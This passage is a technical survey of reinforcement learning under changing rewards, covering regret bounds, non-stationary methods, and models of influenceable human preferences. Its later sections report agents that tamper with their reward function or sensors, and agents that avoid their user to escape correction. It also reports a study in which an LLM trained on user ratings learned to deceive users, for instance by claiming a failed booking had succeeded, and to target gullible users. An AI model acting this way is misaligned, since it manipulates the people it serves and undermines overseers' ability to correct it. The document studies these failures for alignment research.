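The first self keeps full control when $\eta=1$, while the agent ignores past preferences and replans at every step when $\eta=0$. Resetting the weights every $N$ steps is simpler, but then the procrastinator takes a day off every $N$ days.

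Pitis tested historical discounting on a procrastinator whose tastes change. Over the first ten days, it gradually stops wanting immediate play and comes to value an occasional day off, with a discount factor of 0.9. The results were:

| $\eta$ | Behaviour | Value to the first self |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
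| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1.00 | Play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With $\eta=0.90$, the first self keeps 97 per cent of its best possible value, and the later preferences still take over within a few weeks. The first self loses little from the compromise because it discounts the distant future heavily. It would lose more if it were very patient.

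The axioms don't determine $\eta$, and historical discounting also makes the choice of $\gamma_\Sigma$ matter. Suppose the procrastinator's tastes stay the same and $\eta=0.85$. On the second day, if $\gamma_\Sigma=0.9$, play earns 0.311 and work earns 0.300, so the agent plays again. If $\gamma_\Sigma=0.5$, play earns 0.500 and work earns 0.504, so the agent chooses work.

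## What should an agent aim for when rewards change unpredictably?

The agents in the previous section knew their future rewards and differed only in how they discounted them, but often an agent doesn't know its future rewards. *Online Markov Decision Processes* (Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour, 2009) gives the example of a shop manager who decides in each period how much stock to order. The manager can estimate how much customers will buy, but prices and storage costs may change for reasons outside the shop. The transitions stay the same, while the reward function $r_t$ changes from step to step without any known rule.

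When rewards change unpredictably, no policy chosen in advance is optimal for every possible reward sequence. Suppose there is one state with two actions, left and right, and exactly one of them gives a reward of 1 at each step. Always going left earns the maximum total reward if left is always the rewarded action, and nothing if it never is. An agent with probabilities for the possible reward sequences could maximise its expected return. But Ma, Zhang and Sugiyama (2015), in *Online Markov decision processes with policy iteration*, consider expected total reward meaningless as a target when the agent has no information about future rewards. Researchers instead compare the agent's total reward with that of a benchmark chosen in hindsight, and call the shortfall regret.

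### Static and dynamic regret

Static regret compares the agent with the best single policy for the rewards that actually occurred:

$$\text{Static regret}=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s^{\pi}_t,a^{\pi}_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s^{\pi}_t$ and $a^{\pi}_t$ are the states and actions of an agent that follows the stationary policy $\pi$ throughout, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are those of the learning agent. There is no discounting. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero.

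Dynamic regret allows the benchmark to change as well. Zhao, Li and Zhou (2022), in *Dynamic Regret of Online Markov Decision Processes*, define it for any sequence of policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$:

$$\text{Dynamic regret}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s^{\pi_{1:T}}_t,a^{\pi_{1:T}}_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the benchmark uses $\pi_t$ at step $t$. Static regret is the special case in which the benchmark is the best sequence that never changes.

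An agent can have low static regret and still perform poorly. Suppose left gives a reward of 1 only on odd steps, and right gives a reward of 1 only on even steps. Over an even number of steps $T$, either fixed action earns $T/2$, and an agent that chooses by tossing a coin earns the same on average. Its expected static regret is therefore 0. But a policy that chooses left on odd steps and right on even steps earns $T$, so the coin-tosser's expected dynamic regret against that policy is $T/2$.

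Static regret also depends on how the designer defines the state. If the state records whether the step is odd or even, the alternating policy is stationary and the best fixed policy earns $T$, so an agent has to learn to alternate to achieve low static regret. Adding a clock to the state works as it does for known schedules, but the designer has to guess the right period.

### An expert algorithm in every state

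With a single state, the problem is called prediction with expert advice. One standard method, weighted majority, gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. After each step, it multiplies the weight of every action by $\beta^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward that action would have earned and $\beta$ is slightly above 1. With a suitable $\beta$, its static regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log|A|}$ for any sequence of rewards. In the alternating example with $\beta=1.1$, it earns about 488 over 1,000 steps, so its static regret is about 12, but a policy that uses a clock would have earned 1,000.

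One could apply this method to an MDP by treating every policy as an expert, but even a small MDP has too many policies for this to be practical. Even-Dar and colleagues instead run a separate expert algorithm in each state. They assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities and that, after each step, it learns the entire reward function, including the rewards for states it didn't visit. Their algorithm, MDP-E, repeats these steps:

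1. The expert algorithm in each state $s$ gives a probability for each action. Together these probabilities form the policy $\pi_t$.
2. The agent takes one action according to $\pi_t$ and then sees $r_t$.
3. For every state and action, the agent calculates a value $Q_t(s,a)$, as if $r_t$ would last forever.
4. The expert algorithm in state $s$ receives $Q_t(s,a)$ as the reward for action $a$ and updates its weights.

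The value in step 3 is

$$Q_t(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\big(r_t(s_i,a_i)-\rho_t(\pi_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_1=s,\;a_1=a\Big]$$

where the agent follows $\pi_t$ after its first action, and $\rho_t(\pi)$ is the long-run average reward of $\pi$ under $r_t$. An action that earns little now but leads to a profitable state can therefore have a high value. If the local algorithms received only immediate rewards, they would never learn to make such moves.

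These values are the right feedback because of an identity that holds for any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$\rho_t(\pi)-\rho_t(\pi_t)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\pi}\big[Q_t(s,\pi)-Q_t(s,\pi_t)\big]$$

Here $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$, and $Q_t(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q_t(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi$. Since $d_\pi$ doesn't change over time, the total regret over all steps is a weighted average of the local algorithms' regrets. Each of these is small, so the total is small.

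The identity concerns long-run averages, but the agent uses each policy for only one step, from a state that depends on its earlier policies. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore assume that the effect of the past fades. Under any policy, the difference between two distributions over states is multiplied by at most $e^{-1/\tau}$ per step, where $\tau$ is the mixing time. Because the expert algorithms also change their probabilities slowly, the agent's distribution over states stays close to the long-run distribution of its current policy. The resulting static regret is at most of order $\tau^2\sqrt{T\log|A|}$. The number of states affects the computing time but not this bound.

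### Learning with less information

Later methods often work with visit frequencies, meaning how often a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of these frequencies. The agent can therefore choose a set of frequencies, observe the rewards, and move towards frequencies that would have earned more, while staying close to its previous choice. Alexander Zimin and Gergely Neu introduced such a method in 2013 for tasks divided into episodes. *Large Scale Markov Decision Processes with Changing Rewards* (Rivera Cardoso, Wang and Xu, 2019) uses a similar idea for continuing tasks, which reduces the dependence on mixing time from $\tau^2$ to $\sqrt\tau$ but adds a logarithmic dependence on the number of states.

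An agent usually sees only the reward for the action it took. It can estimate the others by dividing each observed reward by the probability of observing it. For example, if the agent takes an action in one episode out of four, it counts each reward from that action four times. This gives the right average but adds noise. When transitions are known and the process mixes quickly, Neu and György proved a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$ in *Online Markov Decision Processes under Bandit Feedback*, and Zimin and Neu later achieved a square-root bound for episodic problems.

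If the agent doesn't know the transitions, it doesn't know these probabilities either. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues replaced each one with the highest value consistent with the data. This is safe, but the resulting regret bound is $\sqrt{|S|}$ times the best known lower bound. Two papers from November 2026 closed the gap. Li and Tsuchiya (2026, *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions*) let each observed loss influence the policy gradually over later episodes, which also provide information about how likely the observation was. They also add an estimate of the transition model's error to the losses the agent learns from. Mengxiao Zhang (2026, *B²OMD*) keeps the policy fixed for a block of episodes and uses that block to estimate a correction.

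The main bounds below omit constants and logarithmic factors in time. $K$ is the number of episodes and $H$ is the length of each. In the episodic results, $|S|$ is the total number of states across all $H$ steps.

| Result | Transitions | Rewards the agent sees | Static regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-Dar and colleagues | Known | All | $\tau^2\sqrt{T\log\lvert A\rvert}$ |
| Rivera Cardoso and colleagues | Known | All | $\sqrt{\tau T\log(\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert)}$ |
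| Neu and György | Known | Its own | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Zimin and Neu | Known | Its own | $\sqrt{H\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert K}$ |
| Jin and colleagues | Unknown | Its own | $H\lvert S\rvert\sqrt{\lvert A\rvert K}$ |
| Li and Tsuchiya; Mengxiao Zhang | Unknown | Its own | $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert K}$ |

The last bound is optimal up to logarithmic factors, at least when there are enough episodes. The matching lower bound comes from problems whose rewards never change and whose only difficulty is the unknown transitions. Mengxiao Zhang points out that seeing every reward would therefore barely help an agent that must also learn the transitions.

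"Enough episodes" can be a very large number. Li and Tsuchiya's full bound has a second term, which doesn't grow with $K$, of order $H^2|S|^3|A|^2\max(|S||A|,H^2)$. With 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, this term is about 640 billion, ignoring constants and logarithms. An agent can lose at most 10 per episode, so the guarantee is uninformative for roughly the first 64 billion episodes.

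When there are too many states to list, the agent must describe them with a smaller number of features. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues still obtain regret of order $\sqrt{\tau T}$, times a factor that depends on the problem, if the agent knows the transitions and sees all rewards. But they compare the agent only with policies that the features can represent, so an agent with low regret can still perform badly if all of those policies are bad. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with their method, whose guarantee is strongest when the policies in the comparison set are similar in quality.

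Large problems are harder still when the transition probabilities are unknown. *Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) reviews results for linear MDPs, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of known features. If the agent sees only the rewards it receives, one method achieves regret of order $\sqrt K$ but requires an impractical amount of computation, while a computationally efficient method achieves order $K^{3/4}$. Both results assume that the sequence of reward functions doesn't depend on the agent's actions.

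All of these results also require fixed transitions. In *Experts in a Markov Decision Process* (2004), an earlier version of their work, Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour reported that the problem becomes computationally hard if the transitions change too. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) found apparent gaps in the proof, which assumes the agent commits to a complete deterministic policy before it sees its state. Still, *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) finds that arbitrary changes in transitions can force regret to grow exponentially with the length of an episode. The growth is milder if the changes affect only a few steps of each episode.

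### When the benchmark may change at every step

No algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret for every reward sequence and every benchmark. Suppose that at each of $T$ steps, a fair coin decides which of two actions, left or right, gives a reward of 1, while the other gives 0. Any agent earns $T/2$ on average, because past tosses don't help predict the next one. A benchmark chosen in hindsight takes the rewarded action every time and earns $T$. The average dynamic regret is therefore $T/2$ for every agent, so for each agent there is at least one reward sequence with regret at least that large.

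The same coin shows why static regret has a lower limit of order $\sqrt T$. Over 10,000 tosses, the more frequent side comes up about 5,040 times on average. Static regret compares the agent with always betting on that side, which is chosen after the tosses, so even the best possible agent has a static regret of about 40, compared with a dynamic regret of 5,000.

Dynamic regret can be low if the benchmark changes only a little. Zhao and colleagues measure that change by the path length $P$, the total change in the benchmark's visit probabilities from one episode to the next. For an agent that knows the transitions and sees all rewards, they prove an upper bound on the regret of order $\sqrt{T(H+P)}$, apart from logarithmic factors, and a lower bound of the same order. The agent doesn't need to know $P$. If $P$ grows in proportion to $T$, so does the regret.

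An agent can also do better when rewards are predictable. Zhao and colleagues let the agent guess each reward function before it acts, and their bound on dynamic regret depends on the total squared error of the guesses. In the alternating example, guessing that the rewards will be the same as two steps ago is wrong at most twice, so the dynamic regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$, even though the benchmark switches at every step. If the guesses are bad, the bound is no worse in order than the one without guesses.

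### Variation budgets, restarts and sliding windows

Another approach limits how much the environment can change. In Ortner, Gajane and Auer (2019), in *Variational Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, rewards are random and their averages $\bar r_t(s,a)$ change over time. The variation in rewards is

$$V^r=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\max_{s,a}\big|\bar r_{t+1}(s,a)-\bar r_t(s,a)\big|$$

A similar sum $V^p$ measures changes in the transition probabilities, and the variation budget $V$ is an upper limit on $V^r+V^p$. Rewards that drift by 0.0001 from each step to the next over 10,000 steps change 9,999 times but have a variation of about 1.

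Old data can mislead the agent, so these methods discard it. The simplest way is to restart learning at intervals. Suppose the agent restarts every $W$ steps. Learning from scratch costs about $\sqrt W$ in each interval, or $T/\sqrt W$ in total, while outdated data within the intervals costs at most about $VW$. The two costs are equal when

$$W=\Big(\frac TV\Big)^{2/3},\qquad\text{which gives a regret of order}\qquad V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$$

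With a million steps and $V=1$, the agent should restart every 10,000 steps and, ignoring constants, loses about 10,000 in total. With $V=1{,}000$, it should restart every 100 steps and loses about 100,000.

Ortner and colleagues prove a regret bound of $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}D|S|\sqrt{|A|}$, up to logarithmic factors, where $D$ is the diameter, the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest route. Their restart schedule requires knowing the variation $V$ in advance. For episodic tasks, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, restart Q-learning and come within a factor of $H^{1/3}$ of the best possible regret. Their lower bound also grows as $V^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, so regret is linear in $T$ when $V$ grows in proportion to $T$. Learning without knowing $V$ adds a term of order $T^{3/4}$ to their upper bound.

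A sliding window discards data continuously instead of all at once. Gajane, Ortner and Auer (2018), in *A Sliding-Window Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrarily Changing Rewards*, study abrupt changes in rewards and transitions. Their agent uses only its last $W$ steps to estimate the environment. It then considers every MDP that is consistent with this data and follows the best policy for the most favourable one. Being optimistic in this way makes the agent try actions it knows little about. After $L$ changes, its regret is at most about

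$$2LW+66\,\frac{T}{\sqrt W}\,D|S|\sqrt{|A|\log(T/\delta)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term is the cost of using outdated data after each change, and the second is the cost of learning from so little data. If the agent knows $L$ and $T$, the best window gives a regret of order $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}D^{2/3}|S|^{2/3}|A|^{1/3}$.

An agent that knew when the changes happened could do better by restarting only then. It would learn $L$ times for $T/L$ steps each, with regret of order $L\sqrt{T/L}=\sqrt{LT}$. For a million steps and ten changes, this is about 3,200, compared with 21,500 for $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. An agent that doesn't know the times has to detect the changes to get close to $\sqrt{LT}$.

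In *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, Wei and Luo (2021) proposed MASTER, which runs many copies of a standard learning algorithm for different lengths of time. Short runs can detect large changes quickly, and longer runs can detect smaller changes. MASTER restarts all the copies when the results don't fit an unchanging environment. Wei and Luo reported that its regret is of order $\min(\sqrt{LT},\,V^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T)$ for episodic tasks, and it doesn't need $L$ or $V$ as inputs.

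Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026), in *DARLING*, found an error in Wei and Luo's proof. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of the random schedule, but still uses the original probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to fix the error. They also calculate that, even in their simplest experiments, MASTER would need more than $10^{19}$ episodes before its tests could detect anything.

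Their own method takes random actions in some episodes and uses those episodes only to look for changes in average rewards and transitions. In an unchanging environment, an agent can try apparently bad actions less and less often, but if the environment can change, it has to keep checking them. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Xiaojin Zhang, 2026) shows that some checking is necessary even when rewards have no noise, because a neglected action may have improved.

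DARLING restarts the learner when it detects a change. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{|S||A|H^3LK}$, where $|S|$ now counts the states at a single step. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that this is the best possible for abrupt changes, apart from logarithmic factors. The agent doesn't need to know the number of changes, but the changes must be far enough apart and the agent must be able to reach the states where they occur. A change in a state the agent almost never visits can go undetected for a long time.

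### When rewards react to the agent

Most of these guarantees assume that the reward sequence doesn't depend on what the agent does. Even-Dar and colleagues note that an adversary who could react to the agent's actual trajectory would be too powerful. Suppose there are two states and a coin toss determines the next one, whatever the agent does. The adversary looks at the agent's current state and sets the reward to 0 there and 1 in the other state, so the agent always gets 0. A benchmark policy with its own separate coin tosses would be in the other state half the time, so its expected reward in the regret formula is $T/2$, even though any policy that actually faced this adversary would get 0.

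Rivera Cardoso and colleagues allow rewards to depend on the agent's past and current states, but their bound does not hold in this example if the benchmark's run is independent of the agent's.

Regret can also reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses whether to share or grab, and a partner responds to its previous choice:

| Agent's previous choice | Reward for sharing | Reward for grabbing |
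|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Grab | 0 | 0.2 |

The agent starts as if it had just shared. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that always grabs earns a total reward of 200.7. Its static and dynamic regret are both at most 0, because grabbing gave a higher reward than sharing at every step it experienced. An agent that always shares earns 700 but has a static regret of 200, because static regret is calculated as if the partner would have kept cooperating with an agent that always grabbed.

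In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares the agent with what another policy would have earned from the rewards that policy itself would have caused. If $r^{\pi}_t$ is the reward function at step $t$ after following $\pi$ from the start, then

$$\text{Policy regret}=\max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^{\pi}_t(s^{\pi}_t,a^{\pi}_t)\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

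The agent that always grabs has a policy regret of at least 499.3. Policy regret is calculated from whatever rewards result, and it doesn't determine whether an agent that changes its reward function should judge the change by the old function or the new one.

If the partner reacts only to the previous action, adding that action to the state gives an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward, in which the agent can learn to share. Reactions that last longer require more memory, and permanent ones can make low policy regret impossible. Suppose a secret coin toss selects left or right before the start. If the agent's first action matches the coin, every later step gives a reward of 1, and otherwise 0. Whatever the agent does, its expected policy regret is about $T/2$, because it can't change its first action after learning which one was right.

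## What if the agent's actions change the reward function?

Some agents can change how outcomes are valued. An AI assistant may influence what its user wants, and a program that can edit its own code may be able to edit its reward function. This is different from losing a partner's cooperation, where the agent earns fewer points but each point is worth as much as before. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for fast food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. The assistant can't satisfy both requests. If it could also have talked her out of worrying about her health, it had some control over which request she would end up making.

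Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model such cases as a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It has states $S$, actions $A$, a set $\Theta$ of reward parameters, and a reward function $R_\theta(s,a,s')$ for each parameter $\theta$. The parameter changes along with the state, with probabilities

$$T(s_{t+1},\theta_{t+1}\mid s_t,\theta_t,a_t)$$

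so the agent's action can affect both. For a human user, $\theta$ stands for everything in the person's mind that affects how they judge an action, including preferences, beliefs and moods. Tasks last $H$ steps, without discounting. If one policy is optimal under every $R_\theta$, the agent can simply follow it. If there is no such policy, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous.

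### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, a recommender system either shows Bob conspiracy theories or does nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original views. He rates the two actions as follows:

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's original values | −100 | 10 |
| Bob's changed values | 100 | −100 |

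Each row applies to every step, whatever Bob believes at the time. The original Bob doesn't want to see this material even if he later comes to like it.

Suppose the system maximises real-time reward, which scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step. Over $H$ steps, doing nothing earns $10H$. Showing conspiracy theories at every step earns −100 once and 100 at each later step, or $100(H-2)$. Over two steps, doing nothing is better by 20 to 0. Over three steps, converting Bob is better by 100 to 30, and over ten steps by 800 to 100. By his original values, ten steps of conspiracy theories are worth −1,000.

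Adding $\theta$ to the state, as an earlier section did with the coffee, makes real-time reward Markovian, so standard algorithms can find the best policy. But the designer still has to choose a single reward for showing conspiracy theories to the converted Bob, using 100 to evaluate that step by his current values or −100 to evaluate it by his original values. Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring complete trajectories turns a DR-MDP into an ordinary MDP, if the state includes the history and the agent receives the score at the end. The designer has to choose that rule first.

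Real-time reward also requires the two sets of values to share a scale. Dividing all of the converted Bob's ratings by 20 gives 5 and −5, which rank policies as before. But the agent then never gains by converting him, because each later step earns 5 instead of the 10 from doing nothing. Asking Bob for more accurate numbers may not help. If the original Bob could raise his penalty to prevent the conversion, the converted Bob could raise his rating in response, and so on indefinitely.

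An agent that maximises real-time reward can influence a person even when the person's original and influenced values both favour inaction. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a person rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50, while influencing the person at every step except the last earns 185.

### The reluctant poet

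A designer might instead judge every step by the user's initial values, so that the agent gets no credit for changing the user's mind. This protects Bob if he starts with his original views. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the agent keeps him one, and would convert him again if he recovered. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They also describe a cooking game in which a player at first likes only delivering finished plates but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. A robot that maximises the player's initial reward has a reason to keep them away from the onions, so that they don't come to enjoy working with them.

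Maximising a person's initial reward function can also change that person's values. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet if he becomes one. An assistant that maximises his initial reward encourages him to start writing and never to stop, although Derek, once a poet, rates each step at −10. The assistant gets no reward for changing his values, and the change is a side effect of giving him what he first wanted.

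### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. In the table, $\pi_0$ is the policy of always doing nothing, $R_\theta$ is short for $R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, and $V_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total of $R_\theta$ under policy $\pi$. For each objective, the agent maximises the expected value of the sum.

| Objective | Formula | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$ | Pays for making the user easier to please |
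| Final reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_H}$ | Ignores any objections the user had before changing |
| Initial reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}$ | Can lock in the initial values or lead away from them |
| Natural shifts reward | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_0)\,R_\theta$ | Gives up on improving values beyond their natural course, and can still cause harmful change |
| Constrained real-time reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}$, using only policies under which $\theta$ evolves as it would under $\pi_0$ | Often permits only inaction |
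| Myopic reward | $R_{\theta_t}$ for the current step only | Allows harmful influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}$ for a chosen $\theta^*$ | Someone has to decide which values are correct |
| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient policy among those with $V_\theta(\pi)\ge V_\theta(\pi_0)$ for every $\theta$ | Often permits only inaction |

A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reward function. A UD policy is Pareto efficient if no other UD policy scores higher under one reward function and at least as high under all the others.

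Under the final reward objective, the assistant converts Bob even if the task lasts a single step, because the step that changes him is evaluated under his new values. Under the initial, natural-shifts and myopic objectives, it leaves Bob alone if he starts with his original views, but it pushes Derek into poetry. Under the constrained objective and ParetoUD, it avoids both outcomes by doing nothing in either case. ParetoUD allows influence when all of a person's possible selves agree. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate staying undecided as the worst outcome, so the assistant may persuade Taylor to take up either career.

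A different story with the same numbers can change which policy seems right. Diana is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has energy, she rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. The numbers are the same as in Bob's example, but many people would approve of the nudge here. No rule that uses only the states, transitions and rewards can treat the two cases differently. A richer description might distinguish them, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect every morally relevant fact in practice.

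Several of the objectives roughly match how existing systems are trained. Training a recommender on clicks with reinforcement learning resembles real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a language model on human ratings resembles final reward, because the rater judges an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. These comparisons require, among other things, that the system can infer the rater's state of mind from the data.

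### Which self should decide?

Philosophers have long argued about decisions that change the person who makes them, and Carroll and colleagues relate several of their positions to the objectives. Parfit discussed a "present-aim theory", under which people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to their future ones. This is close to initial reward, recalculated at each moment. James Griffin criticised adding up well-being moment by moment, as real-time reward does. Krister Bykvist held that people should consider everyone they might become and how each would judge the resulting life. His proposal relies on the judgement of future selves, so it is hard to apply when someone else may have manipulated them.

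Edna Ullmann-Margalit doubted that anyone can make such big decisions rationally, because the choice changes the standards for judging it. L. A. Paul developed a related argument. Richard Pettigrew replied that a person can take a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. His approach gives an answer in Bob's case once someone sets the weights and puts the utilities on a common scale. But Carroll and colleagues point out that reassessing the weights at every decision could produce inconsistent plans, the problem Pitis studied for conflicting discount rates.

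A related debate is about nudges, which are attempts by institutions to steer people's choices. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Converting Bob would pass that test. Pettigrew's stricter condition requires people to agree both before and after the nudge, which protects Bob but also rules out nudging Diana. Unambiguous desirability extends his condition from single nudges to whole policies.

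Other philosophers appeal to an ideal judge. Roderick Firth's ideal observer is fully informed and impartial, and Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed following what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Both ideas resemble privileged reward with a $\theta^*$ that no real person reaches, so a designer can't learn it by asking. Carroll and colleagues suspect that no single definition of optimal behaviour will work for changing preferences. They are cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without having settled the theory.

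### Long and short horizons

The first step of converting Bob yields 110 less reward than doing nothing, and each later step yields 90 more, so converting him is always worthwhile if the task is long enough. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for finite, deterministic DR-MDPs with two reward functions and an irreversible change (unlike Bob's). Suppose some policy earns a higher long-run average of real-time reward after the change than any policy can earn without it. Then, for every sufficiently large $H$, all policies that maximise real-time reward cause the change, because the reward lost in causing it is fixed while the benefit keeps growing with $H$.

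Limiting the agent to short horizons removes some of these incentives, because an agent that plans three steps ahead can't discover a form of manipulation that takes five. But short horizons don't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but erodes the user's trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead chooses it. Planning further ahead may prevent this, and YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

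There may be no horizon that is safe in general. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step, while influencing the user earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, then 1 less each step. With a horizon of one step, the agent can't change the user's values. Influence is possible but suboptimal for horizons of two to five steps, optimal for six to fifteen, and suboptimal again from sixteen on.

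A system can also plan further ahead than its designers realise. Suppose a recommender picks the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and its designers keep retraining it on the results. The prediction already includes the effects of later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealised conditions, this process converges to the policy a long-horizon agent would learn.

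### Agents that can change their own reward function

The same question arises when the reward function is a piece of software within the agent's reach. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward is

$$R(s_t;\theta_t)=\theta^{\text{diamond}}_t\times(\text{diamonds in goal})+\theta^{\text{rock}}_t\times(\text{rocks in goal})$$

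The user wants diamonds, but the parameters start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. They switch to the correct values if the agent passes the user. The agent can also flip either parameter by standing on a particular square.

A standard agent at time $k$ maximises $\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_t)$, so the future reward function judges the future. The alternative is for the current reward function to judge it, by maximising $\sum_{t>k}R(s_t;\theta_k)$. This removes the direct gain from setting both parameters to +1. But if the parameters change, the agent's later actions will serve a different goal, and its behaviour depends on whether it takes that into account:

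| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Judges by the future reward function | Sets both parameters to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Judges by the current one and plans for its own change of goal | Avoids the user and the parameter squares, and collects rocks |
| Judges by the current one and ignores the coming change | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction and collects diamonds |

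The last two agents resemble the sophisticated and naive agents in the section on discounting. The naive agent wrongly believes it will stick to its plan. That belief left it worse off at the gym, but here it makes the agent easier to correct. A sophisticated agent protects its reward function from both accidental changes and changes by its user. Everitt and colleagues say the better choice depends on whether it matters more to prevent accidents or to let the user correct the agent. They cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends towards naive behaviour, while some versions of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, tend towards sophisticated behaviour.

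The naive agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if the rewards depend only on the state and the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A user's values are not private in this sense, because people act on what they want. For example, an assistant whose current goal is to make its user fit could achieve more by making the user enjoy exercise. Harmful side effects are also still possible. While Derek is ambitious, an agent that judges by his current values encourages him to become a poet, and it stops only when he is already unhappy.

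Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that plan for corrections without resisting them. One treats the intended reward function as an unknown fact and the user's corrections as evidence about it, so it goes to the user as soon as it can. Another predicts what the reward function would have become if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there, and maximises that function. Neither gains by changing the reward function to something easier to satisfy. But both may gain from more information, which an agent could obtain in harmful ways, such as by forcefully interrogating the user. The first agent also needs a model of how corrections relate to what the user wants, and it may ignore a valid correction if that model is wrong.

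An agent can also tamper with the input to its reward function without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. If some deterministic policy reliably does the task, a history-dependent reward for following that policy, like the one in the dispute about coherence arguments, can prevent this tampering. But a designer who knew the policy could program it directly. Such a reward also can't stop the agent from replacing the reward function, because the old function no longer determines the agent's rewards after the replacement.

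### Language models trained on user feedback

Experiments show that a language model can learn to manipulate the users who rate it, at least when other language models simulate those users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The training used 128,000 opening prompts across four kinds of conversation.

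Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged drug use, violence or theft in therapy-like conversations when users wanted it to. It told users that a failed booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. It left out the risks when users asked whether to try something harmful, and it agreed with extreme political opinions. Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

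When only 2 per cent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with the rest. The user descriptions hinted that these users were gullible, but Williams and colleagues report that the result didn't depend on that hint. The trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and no better.

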